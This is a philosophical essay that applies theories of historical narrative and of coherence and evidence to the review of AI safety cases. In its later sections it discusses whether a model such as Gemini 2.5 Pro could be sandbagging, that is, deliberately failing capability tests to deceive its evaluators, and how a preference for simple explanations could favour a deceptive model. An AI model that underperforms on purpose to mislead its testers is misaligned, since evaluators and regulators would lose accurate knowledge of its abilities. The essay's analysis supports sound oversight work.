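A chemist can often use another chemist's result without reading how she got it. Mink thought historians can seldom do this. In *Back to the Future*, Roth (2016) quotes his remark that "where scientists can note each other's results, historians must read each other's books."

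According to what philosophers call the non-detachability thesis, a historian's main conclusion can't be separated from her narrative. She conveys it through the whole narrative, by the order in which she presents events and the connections she draws between them, rather than proving it in a final sentence. If someone asks why they should accept it, she can't just list the evidence, because the same evidence might fit another account. She has to show again how she arranged it. Mink compares this to an anecdote about Schubert, who was asked what a sonata meant and answered by playing it again.

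Mink's thesis concerns large conclusions about what a period or a conflict amounted to. He doesn't deny that historians also make discoveries that fit into a sentence. For example, a newly found letter may prove that a minister knew of a plan in March, and other historians can use this fact without reading the book that reported it.

### A disputed war

The Thirty Years War shows how historians can agree on the sentences and disagree about the narrative. No historian seriously disputes any of the following:

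- In 1618, Protestant nobles in Prague threw two Catholic governors out of a castle window.
- In 1620, a Catholic army defeated the Bohemian rebels near Prague.
- In 1630, Lutheran Sweden landed an army in northern Germany.
- In 1631, Catholic France agreed to subsidise the Swedish army.
- In 1635, Catholic France declared war on Catholic Spain.
- In 1648, the Holy Roman Emperor made peace with Sweden and France.
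- France and Spain went on fighting until 1659.

In the traditional account, the Thirty Years' War was a war of religion that gradually turned into a struggle for power. The historian S. H. Steinberg argued in 1966 that the name was misleading, and that the fighting in Germany was part of a conflict over the domination of Europe that lasted from 1600 to 1660. Peter Wilson, in *Europe's Tragedy* (2009), treated the war as a separate conflict over the political and religious order of the Holy Roman Empire, though one connected with Spain's wars against the Dutch and the French.

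The same facts play different roles in each account. In the traditional story, the French subsidy of 1631 is the moment when political interest overtakes faith. Steinberg can treat it as one more move in a contest already under way, and Wilson can treat it as foreign intervention in a quarrel about the Empire. In Wilson's account the peace of 1648 settles the war, but in Steinberg's it settles only part of a larger conflict, because France and Spain fought for another eleven years.

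Even the sentence "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" depends on hindsight. The philosopher Arthur Danto called it a narrative sentence because it describes an earlier event by reference to a later one. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens. The Chronicler would see the governors fall from the window but could not know that a thirty-year war had begun.

### How can a narrative be true?

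In *Narrative Form as a Cognitive Instrument* (1978), Mink argued that common beliefs about historical narratives conflict with one another. His argument about truth has five steps:

1. A historian who tells a narrative claims that each event happened, and also that the events were related in the way she describes.
2. A list of statements joined by "and" is true exactly when every statement in it is true. But such a list is only a chronicle, in which one thing happens and then another. It leaves out the many other relations that make a narrative one of failure, for example, or of plans that events overtook.
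3. The truth of every sentence therefore does not establish the truth of the narrative.
4. Evidence can settle whether an event happened, or whether one event caused another. No accepted procedure settles whether the whole combination of relations is right.
5. The historian therefore claims a kind of truth that she has no accepted way of defending.

An obvious reply to the third step is to add the missing relations to the list. If Wilson thinks the war was about the order of the Empire, he can add a sentence saying so, and his account is true if all its sentences are true. Mink answers that the form of a narrative can be shown but not stated, an idea he adapts from Ludwig Wittgenstein. This seems too strong, because historians routinely state the thesis of a book, usually in its introduction. Still, a reader has to read a good part of the book to learn what "about the order of the Empire"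 means or why Wilson believes it.

The fourth step is also too strong. Mink thinks that evidence doesn't favour one possible story over another, but the French subsidy to Sweden clearly counts against a story in which every ruler fought for his faith. He himself says that one historical narrative can replace another, for example when a historian shows that seemingly arbitrary acts followed a consistent policy. A weaker form of Mink's problem remains, because evidence can rule out some narratives but several incompatible ones may still fit all the facts.

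He found a related problem in combining narratives. If there is only one past, true accounts of its different parts should fit together into a longer true account. But narratives cannot be combined this way, because each has a beginning, a middle and an end, and joining it to another changes what these are. For example, if an editor prints Wilson's account of the Empire's war as the first part of a history that runs to 1659, the peace of 1648 is no longer the end of the story, so the events before it no longer lead up to the end. The longer history may have a unity of its own, but this replaces the unity of the original account.

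Mink doubts that rival historians are even arranging the same events, because nobody has a standard way of dividing the past into events. A war consists of battles, a battle of engagements, and an engagement of the actions of individual soldiers. Steinberg and Wilson disagree in part about whether the fighting between 1618 and 1648 was one event or several.

Mink thinks these problems come from the assumption that the past is an untold story that historians discover, which few people would defend if it were stated openly. In the eighteenth century, many thinkers believed in Universal History, the idea that all human events belong to a single story with one theme. Immanuel Kant suggested in 1784 that the theme was the slow development of human reason and political institutions. Historians no longer try to write such a story, but Mink argues that people still imagine the past as an untold story,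 and he wanted to abandon this assumption too. In his view, individual facts about the past are fixed, but people give the past its larger significance when they construct narratives about it.

### Replies and later positions

Roth presents the problem as a dilemma. Historians cannot write history without some narrative structure, but philosophers have had no way to evaluate a narrative as knowledge. An account of the past therefore either lacks narrative and is not really history, or has it and cannot be rationally assessed. Most later positions try to avoid one half of this dilemma.

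Hayden White, whom Mink influenced, emphasised the historian's choice of form. *Metahistory* (1973) describes several strategies by which historians make an account seem to explain something. One is "emplotment", which means giving events the plot of a romance, comedy, tragedy or satire. A historian could tell the Thirty Years War as a tragedy about the ruin of Germany, or as a comedy in the old sense, where enemies are finally reconciled in 1648. According to Mink, White held that this choice depends on the historian's imagination, not on arguments from evidence. This explains why historians who agree on the facts may never settle their differences, but it does little to help a reader decide which historian to believe.

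Stephen Turner (2011), in *Collingwood and Weber vs. Mink*, tries to show that some facts about the past do not depend on any narrative. He draws on neuroscience research on how people "mirror" the actions of others and simulate their thoughts. He thinks this gives people knowledge of what someone is doing or thinking that does not have to come from a story. A historian could then establish what the Prague rebels intended, whatever larger account she later gives of their rebellion. This is a reasonable correction if Mink meant that no fact about the past is historical until it has a place in a narrative. It leaves Mink's point about larger conclusions mostly untouched, because a conclusion about a thirty-year war is not about any one person's thoughts.

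Paul Roth, who studied under Mink, accepts that historical explanations have these peculiar features but argues that such explanations are still legitimate. In *The Philosophical Structure of Historical Explanation* (2020), he defines "essentially narrative explanations" by four features. They don't combine into larger ones, they use no standard descriptions of events, and what they explain can't be separated from the narrative that explains it. A narrative sentence of Danto's kind can also express what they explain. For example, the outbreak of the Thirty Years War didn't exist as an event to explain until someone connected 1618 with what came later.

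Roth goes further than many historians would, arguing that there must be several pasts rather than one fixed past. He also argues that people need a narrative history of science to explain what counts as a science, so scientists can't dismiss narrative as a lesser form of explanation. He accepts that evidence constrains historians who choose between forms, but he thinks the evaluation of many histories will depend more on how they frame events than on questions of fact.

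Jouni-Matti Kuukkanen looked for a middle way in *Postnarrativist Philosophy of Historiography* (2015). He keeps what he calls the narrativist insight, that a history book contains a unifying thesis which its hundreds of pages explain and support. But he treats the book as an argument for that thesis and the writing of history as a rational practice. Readers can then ask whether the historian has justified her thesis, without asking whether it matches a story that already existed in the past. So Steinberg and Wilson each have to defend a claim about the war to other historians, who can judge how well they defend it.

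Critics doubt that Kuukkanen has abandoned the older position. He says he rejects holism, the view that the parts of a history get their meaning from the whole, but Roth thinks the insight he keeps depends on a form of it. Rogacz (2018) uses Kuukkanen's own examples to argue that Kuukkanen is still a narrativist by his own criteria. If these critics are right, a reader can't assess the thesis separately from the book as easily as Kuukkanen suggests.

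In *Knowledge and Narrative*, Chiel van den Akker (2025) also treats a thesis as central. He argues that a historian's thesis redescribes the actions and events she studies and so makes them into a whole with a beginning, a middle and an end. He takes an example of redescription from the *Odyssey*, in which Telemachus fetches weapons from the armoury but leaves the door open, and his father's enemies arm themselves. "He fetched weapons" and "he made it possible for the enemy to arm" describe the same deed, but Telemachus could have given only the first description at the time.

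Van den Akker uses this difference to argue, with Mink and against Alasdair MacIntyre, that stories are told and not lived. MacIntyre held that people live stories before anyone tells them, and pointed out that people anticipate how they will later look back on what they do. Van den Akker replies that they still can't understand their actions through consequences that have not yet happened, as a narrator can. Much of the interest of a story comes from this gap between what the narrator knows and what the characters know.

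Van den Akker has also proposed a "pragmatist theory of narrative truth", which borrows ideas from the philosophy of language. *The Content of the Narrative*, a review essay in *History and Theory*, suggests that simpler distinctions might serve the same purpose and expresses doubt that philosophers of history need so much philosophy of language.

### From histories to safety cases

None of these philosophers wrote about safety cases, so applying their ideas to one goes beyond what they claimed, but some of the ideas fit well. Two people can agree about every test result in a safety case and still disagree about what the results show together. For example, they can agree that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed DeepMind's awareness tasks but disagree about whether it was sandbagging. Their agreement on the test result is like Steinberg and Wilson's agreement on the date of the French subsidy.

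The dispute about Gemini, however, concerns a fact about the model, and further tests could help settle it, such as those Clymer and colleagues propose running after fine-tuning. Two historians may already have all the evidence they will ever get, but a reviewer can often ask the developer for another experiment, and should usually do so before choosing between two accounts by judgement alone.

Mink's modes also describe the different tasks in a review quite well. A reviewer who calculates a failure rate works in the theoretical mode, and one who decides whether a model is above or below a capability threshold works in the categoreal mode. Anthropic's judgement about Claude Mythos Preview was configurational, because the company had to decide how dangerous several of its own errors were together. No general law covers such a combination, and nobody can look up its failure rate.

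Writing the missing relations down as claims does not always remove the need for synoptic judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby's side-claims do something like this, so in this respect a safety case can do what Mink thought a narrative could not. But somebody still has to judge whether each side-claim is true, and judging whether a list of hazards is complete takes a view of the whole system.

Mink's discussion of relevance suggests why nobody has reduced this task to a rule. People easily notice when a storyteller wanders off the point, but nobody has stated general criteria for what belongs in a story. Causal connection is not enough, because many of an event's causes and effects don't belong in a story about it. Safety engineers are somewhat better off, because hazard analysis gives them systematic ways to search for omissions. These methods catch some, but engineers still have to decide which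 of the countless possible interactions deserve attention.

The non-detachability thesis applies only in part to safety cases. It combines a point about what a conclusion means with a point about why anyone should accept it. A reader can learn what Steinberg meant by a conflict over the domination of Europe only by seeing how he used the idea. But a board member doesn't need to read DeepMind's paper to understand the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in its deployment, provided that someone has defined severe harm. If the model did cause such harm, the claim would be false however coherent the argument was.

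The reasons for accepting a safety claim may still be hard to detach from the case as a whole. If a regulator asks why the evaluators found twenty residual doubts negligible together, they may only be able to go through the case again and explain how they see it, much as Schubert replayed the sonata. Historians can accept such answers because their readers can compare several books and disagree for decades. A regulator has to decide whether the developer may deploy the model, and that decision affects people who have never read the case.

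Safety cases may also fail to combine, though for a more ordinary reason than Mink's. A company might have a sound case for a coding assistant that depends on engineers reading every change the assistant makes. It might also have a sound case for an AI tool that reviews routine changes so that engineers can read fewer of them. Deploying both would make the main assumption of the first case false. Mink would expect trouble from merging two accounts, but here the trouble comes from an interaction between the systems, which an engineer can describe and test for.

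A much greater obstacle to using Mink's account in a safety review is that the review takes place before the events it is concerned with. Mink held that knowing an event in retrospect differs in kind from anticipating it, partly because there is no story of the future for the event to belong to. In Barrett and colleagues' scenario of a Google Cloud outage, an investigator could later describe one engineer's approval of a code change as the approval that caused the outage, but on the day it would have looked like any other approval. A reviewer who has finished reading a safety case has followed its argument to the end, but she has not followed the deployment. With respect to the deployment, she is more like Gallie's cricket spectator, except that she cannot be sure she knows everyone and everything involved.

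Mink defended synoptic judgement as a way of understanding and did not claim that it predicts anything. He admitted that historians have no accepted procedure for confirming it. His account alone therefore gives a reviewer no reason to trust her grasp of a safety case as a guide to future risk. She may feel that everything fits because it does, or because she has arranged incomplete evidence in a satisfying way.

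Believers in Universal History had a similar difficulty. Kant expected history to lead to a federation of nations, and he was willing to treat any number of wars as the terror that would eventually drive people to it, so no future event could count against his story. A safety argument has the same weakness if its author would read a failed test as proof that the model lacks an ability and a passed test as proof that the test was too easy. A good protection against this is to say which findings would change the conclusion, as METR asked Anthropic to do.

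Mink also describes a lecture in Jena in May 1789, in which Friedrich Schiller said that only universal history could explain how Europe had come to enjoy a stable and lasting peace. The French Revolution began less than two months later. A single forecast, whether right or wrong, doesn't show how reliable synoptic judgement generally is. To find out how far to trust reviewers who judge a safety case as a whole, someone would have to compare many of their verdicts with what later happened.

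## Does the coherence of an argument make its claims more probable?

A reviewer may take the fact that everything in a safety case fits together as a reason to believe it. Some philosophers would agree, because they hold that evidence never bears on one claim alone and that mutual support can justify claims that no single test establishes. Work in probability theory since the 1990s has clarified when this is right. Agreement can raise the probability of a claim a good deal if it comes from independent sources that each carry some information. It raises the probability much less when one author has written all the claims to fit together.

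### Why evidence seldom bears on a single claim

In 1906, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction from it, he also needs assumptions about his instruments and about the rest of physics:

(H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) ⊃ O

Here H is the hypothesis, each A is a further assumption, and O is the predicted observation. If O does not occur, at least one of the statements on the left is false, but logic alone does not determine which.

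Trpin and Justin describe a recent example in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*. In 2011, the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light between the CERN laboratory and Gran Sasso in Italy. The result was statistically very strong but contradicted relativity. Many physicists blamed the equipment, because relativity agreed with so much else, and investigators eventually found a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

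In 1951, the philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all beliefs, a view now called confirmation holism. He added that a person can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough other beliefs.

DeepMind's tests of situational awareness illustrate Duhem's point that a hypothesis can be tested only together with other assumptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures show that it lacks situational awareness only if we also assume, for example, that it was trying.

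A reviewer who cannot tell whether the model was trying therefore cannot judge its awareness either. This is a good objection to judging each claim in isolation, but not to writing the claims down separately. Bloomfield and Rushby's side-claims are a way to list Duhem's further assumptions, and testers can often check one of these directly, as the OPERA investigators checked the cable. Holism also means developers can always excuse a bad result by blaming the test. And it does not show that a group of claims is likely to be true just because the claims fit together well.

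### Witnesses who agree

Coherentists try to show that coherence makes claims more probable. Their theory starts from an old puzzle: if every belief needs a reason, and every reason needs another, the demand for reasons never ends. Foundationalists end the demand at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. Coherentists such as Laurence BonJour, in a 1985 book, deny that reasons form a line. In his view, coherence justifies a whole system of beliefs, and a single belief is justified by its place in that system.

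A fairy tale can also be coherent, and two coherent systems can contradict each other. Erik Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, notes that most leading coherentists therefore give a special role to beliefs close to experience.

The best-known argument that coherence makes claims more probable comes from the philosopher C. I. Lewis. In 1946 he imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each report may deserve little trust by itself. But a false witness could have told any of a great many stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if several false witnesses told the same one.

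Suppose, as in an example from *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, that a crime has ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith, so the probability that he did it is 0.1. An investigator asks witnesses whether it was Smith, and each says yes with probability 0.8 if it was and 0.2 if it was not. Each independent "yes" then multiplies the odds of Smith's guilt by four. The odds rise from 1 to 9 at the start to 4 to 9 after one "yes", a probability of about 0.31, and to 16 to 9 after two, a probability of 0.64.

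If the second witness merely copies the first, she will say yes after the first does, whoever committed the crime, so the probability stays at 0.31. If neither witness saw anything, and each says yes half the time regardless of the truth, it stays at 0.1. The reports agree perfectly in all three situations, so the investigator cannot tell from their agreement alone how much to believe them.

Agreement between witnesses is stronger evidence when there are more wrong answers they could give. Suppose the investigator asks the witnesses to name the criminal, and that they are right 80% of the time and otherwise name one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If Smith is innocent, a witness names him only about 2% of the time. Two independent witnesses who name him then raise the probability of his guilt to about 0.99. Many tests in a safety case are more like the yes-or-no question. The model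 either passes or fails, so two flawed tests can easily agree.

### Can agreement make up for worthless sources?

Lewis thought that each report needed some credibility of its own before their agreement could support the claim, but BonJour held that enough agreement between independent witnesses would support their story even if no report had any credibility of its own. Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that Lewis was right under two conditions, and Olsson proved this more generally in 2002. Let A be the claim and E₁ and E₂ the two reports of it.

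- **Independence:** given that A is true, or given that it is false, the first report does not change the probability of the second.
- **No individual credibility:** P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A).

If a report leaves the probability of A unchanged, it is equally likely whether A is true or false, so it multiplies the odds of A by one. Because the reports are independent, their combined factor is the product of their separate factors, which is also one. Hence P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A).

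Coherentists have questioned both conditions. William Roche argues that BonJour needed only witnesses whose reports would each, alone, leave the reported claim at a probability of 0.5. In the Smith example, a report that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the odds by nine, and two such reports raise it to 0.9. BonJour's conclusion then holds, but a report that strong has credibility of its own. Huemer later decided that his proof had used the wrong definition of independence. He found weaker versions of both conditions under which agreement can raise the probability, though he did not show that it must.

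### The impossibility theorems

A more coherent set of claims is not always more probable, even when every source carries information. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann (2006) proved this for every measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations. One of the many measures philosophers have proposed divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one of them is.

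It compares two sets of three claims. These are the probabilities, before any reports come in, that a given number of the claims are false.

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Set T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Now three independent, equally reliable sources each report one of the claims in a set. Let x be the probability that a source reports its claim if the claim is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the claim is true. In the Smith example x is 0.25, and a smaller x means a better source. If a₀ is the probability that no claim is false, a₁ that exactly one is, and so on, then

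P(all true | reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

With good sources (x = 0.1), the result is 0.61 for S and 0.65 for T. With poor sources (x = 0.5), the order reverses, with 0.17 for S and 0.15 for T. Good sources rarely make two mistakes, so the main risk is a single false claim, which is more likely in S. Poor sources often make two mistakes, which matters more for T because it has a 70% chance of containing exactly two false claims.

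Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is therefore less likely than the other to be true at some level of reliability. Both sets started with the same 5% chance of being wholly true, so a difference in starting probability cannot explain the reversal. Bovens and Hartmann think the best response is to accept that some pairs of sets cannot be ranked by coherence.

Olsson showed in 2005 that no informative measure of coherence always rises with the probability of truth. His theorem concerns two witnesses who tell the same story to a listener who is unsure whether they are reliable. Agreement on an unlikely story is stronger evidence that the witnesses are reliable, but the story is also less probable to begin with. The result follows because which effect is larger depends on how much the listener trusted the witnesses at the start.

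Agreement can still support a claim under both theorems, as when the second independent witness raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.31 to 0.64. But a reviewer cannot conclude that one safety case is more likely to be right than another just because it is more coherent.

### What simulations add

Coherentists reply that a rule can be useful without always holding. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, tested this by computer. They generated random sets of two to seven claims and checked how well four measures of coherence distinguished the sets in which every claim was true from the rest. On their scale, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. All four measures did better than guessing, but each averaged below 0.75 across all set sizes.

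This modest success depends on a favourable assumption. In every simulation, each claim had a true piece of evidence that made it more probable. A reviewer of a safety case often does not know whether its evidence meets this standard.

Trpin and Justin tested whether it helps to reject evidence that does not fit. Their simulated investigators tried to learn the probabilities in a small model of rain, clouds, a sprinkler and wet grass. Some accepted every batch of observations, while others rejected any batch that would make their picture of the world less coherent.

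Rejecting evidence helped considerably when random errors were common and the investigators' starting beliefs were accurate. It slowed learning when errors were rare and the starting beliefs were poor. It was almost always harmful when some of the observations came from a systematically biased source, although the losses were small compared with the gains when random errors were common. In some runs, the investigators who rejected evidence moved away from the truth while the others moved towards it.

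The OPERA physicists were right to trust the theory over their measurement, because the theory was accurate and a cable was faulty. Physicists studying the electron's charge did less well. Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement was slightly off because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air, and for decades physicists played down better measurements that disagreed with his. A reviewer who discounts one alarming test because the rest of a safety case is reassuring could be right, like the OPERA physicists, or repeating the mistake made after Millikan. If the developer's tests share a bias, the alarming one may be the most informative result she has.

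### Thagard's attempt to compute coherence

The philosopher Paul Thagard has tried to make this kind of judgement explicit with his theory of explanatory coherence. In this theory, a hypothesis coheres with the evidence it explains, and two hypotheses that explain the same evidence compete unless they are connected. An explanation is less coherent if it needs more hypotheses. Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own, which makes the theory a mild form of foundationalism.

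The user lists the propositions and the weighted links between them. A link between cohering propositions is satisfied if the user accepts both or rejects both, and a link between competing propositions is satisfied if the user accepts one and rejects the other. The goal is to accept and reject propositions so that the satisfied links have the greatest possible total weight. Thagard's program ECHO (1989) does this with a small neural network.

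For example, suppose a model fails an awareness test, and a reviewer considers whether it lacks awareness or is sandbagging. The conflict between these explanations has a weight of 2. The test result has a weight of 1, as does each explanation's link to it. Accepting the result and either explanation satisfies 4 of the 5 units of weight, so the explanations are tied. Now suppose the model also fails after training on human demonstrations, and only a lack of awareness explains this. The new result and its link add two units, so "lacks awareness" now satisfies 6 of the 7 units and "sandbagging" satisfies 5.

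This method is holistic by the definition used here, because nobody judges the claims separately and then combines the verdicts. But a second person using the same list and weights would get the same answer, so holistic judgement does not have to be private or unrepeatable.

The main weakness is that the answer depends on somebody's list of what explains what and how much each link should count. If the reviewer enters DeepMind's nine configuration-file tasks as nine observations, they could outweigh a single contrary result from a better test. Another weakness is that the preference for fewer hypotheses would benefit a model that deceives its testers. Sandbagging requires the model to have a motive as well as an ability, so it will tend to lose to the simpler explanation.

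The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that Thagard's links connect only two propositions at a time, though three can conflict even when no two of them do. Thagard reports ways to convert such cases. Some of his defenders, including Ted Poston, think Huemer and Olsson's proof does not apply to the theory because it does not measure support by probability. But a reviewer who has to decide how much risk to accept still needs to know how likely the accepted explanation is to be wrong.

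### Whole stories in court

Courts face a similar choice between weighing items of evidence and comparing explanations. In 1913, the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore designed a chart for working through the evidence in a trial. A lawyer gives every item a numbered symbol and draws lines from it to the facts it supports or undermines, and from those to the facts the court must decide. The chart looks much like a safety-case diagram, and it also shows when a conclusion rests on a single witness. Wigmore did not claim that anyone could calculate the verdict from it.

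Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, American scholars of evidence law, think that courts reason differently. Pardo and Allen (2007) describe legal proof as inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the explanation that would best account for the evidence if it were true. Under their theory, which they call relative plausibility, the court in a civil trial compares the plaintiff's whole account with the defendant's and finds for the side whose account is more plausible. The criminal standard is stricter and requires a plausible account of guilt and no plausible account of innocence.

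In *Relative Plausibility and its Critics* (2018), Pardo and Allen argue that probability gives courts no objective way to measure the strength of testimony. They say it also creates Cohen's difficulty about plaintiffs who have to prove several elements, which they call the conjunction problem. They maintain that their own theory explains legal practice better than the alternatives.

The article drew twenty published commentaries. Schwartz and Sober deny that relative plausibility avoids the conjunction problem, because a plaintiff's story is still a conjunction and can be the better of two stories even when it is probably false. Wittlin, in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, agrees and adds that comparing stories doesn't measure evidence objectively either. She thinks neither problem seriously threatens the accuracy of verdicts under either theory.

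In *How plausible is the relative plausibility theory of proof?*, Ho (2019) mainly questions whether proof is comparative at all. This matters because a party can win a comparison with an account that is probably false. In an invented example, the plaintiff's account is 40% likely and wins because the defendant's is only 25% likely, while accounts that neither side offered make up the remaining 35%.

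Other critics see less of a conflict. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, finds relative plausibility an attractive account of what courts do and thinks it is compatible with the main probability theories. A court could compare two stories by how likely the evidence would be if each were true. Simon (2019), in *Thin empirics*, tends to agree with Pardo and Allen's conclusion but objects that they make an empirical claim without offering testable hypotheses or data. Experiments with jurors provide separate evidence on how people decide.

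The civil version of the theory is too lenient for safety cases, since a developer could win the comparison just because nobody had worked out a good alternative. The criminal version suits the developer's burden of proof better, because the reviewer would have to look for any plausible account on which the model is dangerous and reject the case if they found one. But the definition of "plausible" would need to reflect the stakes. A court might consider an account with a 1% chance of being true implausible, but that chance would still matter a great deal if the harm would be catastrophic.

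### When one interested author writes the whole case

The claims in a safety case are unlike the testimony of Lewis's witnesses because one team writes them all, knows what conclusion it wants, and revises the text until the claims agree. Suppose, for illustration, that a competent team would produce a coherent case for 95% of safe models and for 85% of unsafe models that it wrongly believed to be safe. A reviewer who started at even odds should then be about 53% confident that the model is safe after reading a coherent case. An incoherent case should lower her confidence to 25%, because the team would produce one for 5% of the safe models and 15% of the unsafe ones. She should therefore treat incoherence as a warning but gain little confidence from coherence, which is about as likely whether or not the model is safe.

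A claim counts as an independent report only if something other than the author's wish for a consistent argument determined its content. DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness does not count, because it is DeepMind's own reasoning. It may be right, but a reviewer has to assess the reasons for it, and its agreement with the other claims adds no support. Test results can count, since a model might do better than its developer hoped. But they are not independent of one another if they share a weakness, as correlated research papers do, and as DeepMind's stealth and awareness results would if the model was sandbagging.

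The people who answered Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 were at first closer to separate witnesses, although they worked for the same company and read the same form. But the unanimous result Anthropic first reported came partly from its selective follow-up, so it was weaker evidence than 16 matching answers collected without that follow-up. METR's own tests of the model were much more like the second witness in the Smith example, because Anthropic neither ran them nor chose the results.

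An author can also select which witnesses a reader hears. Suppose an investigator who wants to convict Smith questions ten independent witnesses and presents two who say yes, without mentioning the others. The investigator can almost certainly find two such witnesses if Smith is guilty, but still has about a 62% chance of finding them if Smith is innocent. A reader who knows how the investigator works should therefore raise the probability of guilt only from 0.1 to about 0.15, rather than to 0.64, even if both witnesses are honest and independent. As a real counterpart, Trpin and Justin mention that industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices report positive results more often than other studies do. A reviewer should therefore ask how many evaluations a developer ran, and whether it decided in advance which ones to report.

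A coherent case is also more convincing if its author has compared it with a rival account of the same evidence. DeepMind named sandbagging as a possible defeater, but naming a defeater does not amount to comparing the case with a rival account. Barrett and colleagues came closer by weighing the evidence for each claim, but their counter-cases did not have to offer a full rival explanation of the results.

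A reviewer could write a rival account in which the model has both abilities and deliberately failed the tests. This account would have to explain all the evidence, including the models' frequent success in the decision-sabotage evaluation. A model that hid its abilities everywhere would probably have done worse there, so the result counts somewhat against general sandbagging. The result is still consistent with a model that hides only some abilities. To test for that, the reviewer would have to ask DeepMind for an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results.

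## Do people judge complex cases better as a whole or in parts?

Since the 1920s, researchers have compared experts who weigh evidence in their heads with formulas that combine similar evidence by a fixed rule. The formulas have usually predicted at least as well as the experts, and often better. This favours decomposed judgement, but other experiments show that people can do worse after splitting a question into parts, and that they overlook items missing from a list somebody else wrote. Almost none of this research involved safety cases.

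### Formulas against experts

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported how 3,000 offenders in Illinois had fared on parole. For each offender he counted favourable and unfavourable factors from a list of 21, including the type of crime and the number of previous offences. Three prison psychiatrists made predictions from general impressions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) wrote that they knew of no earlier comparison of the two methods.

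In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinical prediction, in which an expert combines the evidence informally, with statistical prediction, which uses a formula. The first is a form of holistic judgement and the second is a form of decomposed judgement. By Grove and Meehl's later count, the formula did at least as well as the expert in every study, even though the expert had extra information in several of them.

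The separate scores did not have to be precise measurements. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, Wittman combined 30 ratings of each patient. Some were fairly objective, such as the duration of the illness, while others were speculative, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" character. Her scale correctly predicted 90% of the remissions and 85% of the cases that did not improve. The psychiatric staff, who discussed each patient at a conference, correctly predicted 52% and 49%. This result is encouraging for safety cases because a reviewer's verdict on a component claim, such as "moderate support", is often an impression too.

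Grove later collected 136 studies for a meta-analysis, which he and four colleagues published in full in 2000. He counted one method as better only if the difference was large enough to matter, for example 60% correct against 50%. The formula was better in 64 studies, the expert was better in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The experts' training and experience made little difference. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more.

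The gap is larger in some fields than in others. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of job applicants, employees and students. It compared how strongly each kind of prediction correlated with later outcomes, where 0 means useless predictions and 1 means perfect ones.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
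|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Success in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 |

A formula looks more accurate than it is if researchers test it on the same people they used to choose its weights. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts still did no better than the formula. Experts did better in some individual samples, including a group of 38 students for whom the faculty's ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome and the formula only 0.54. The formulas were not very accurate either, since a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in job performance.

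### Why the experts lose

The psychologist Robyn Dawes thought that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. Doctors examined each patient's biopsy, recorded several features of it, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features the doctors had recorded did.

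The weights in the formula matter little. Dawes used graduate students' test scores, their earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college to predict how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate them. A formula with statistically chosen weights had a correlation of 0.38 with the faculty's ratings when tested on new data. Weighting the three factors equally raised the correlation to 0.48. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of only 0.19, although he could calculate that figure from just 23 of the 111 students.

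Even a formula that imitates an expert is usually more accurate than that expert. Researchers can work out how much weight a judge gives to each piece of information on average and then apply those weights to every case. Lewis Goldberg did this in 1970 for 29 clinical psychologists who were diagnosing patients from a personality test, and the imitation did better than 26 of them. The usual explanation is that people weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next because of their mood or an irrelevant detail. In the research that Kuncel and colleagues summarise, experts' departures from their usual weights add little or nothing to the accuracy of predictions, even though an expert might depart from them because she has noticed something important.

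Meehl gave an example of when an expert should overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer learns that he has just broken his leg. However, experts see such exceptions too often and overrule good formulas on weak grounds. A reviewer of a new kind of AI system has a better reason than most to overrule a rule, because whoever wrote it had no experience of such a system. But she still can't be sure that the feature that worries or reassures her justifies overruling it.

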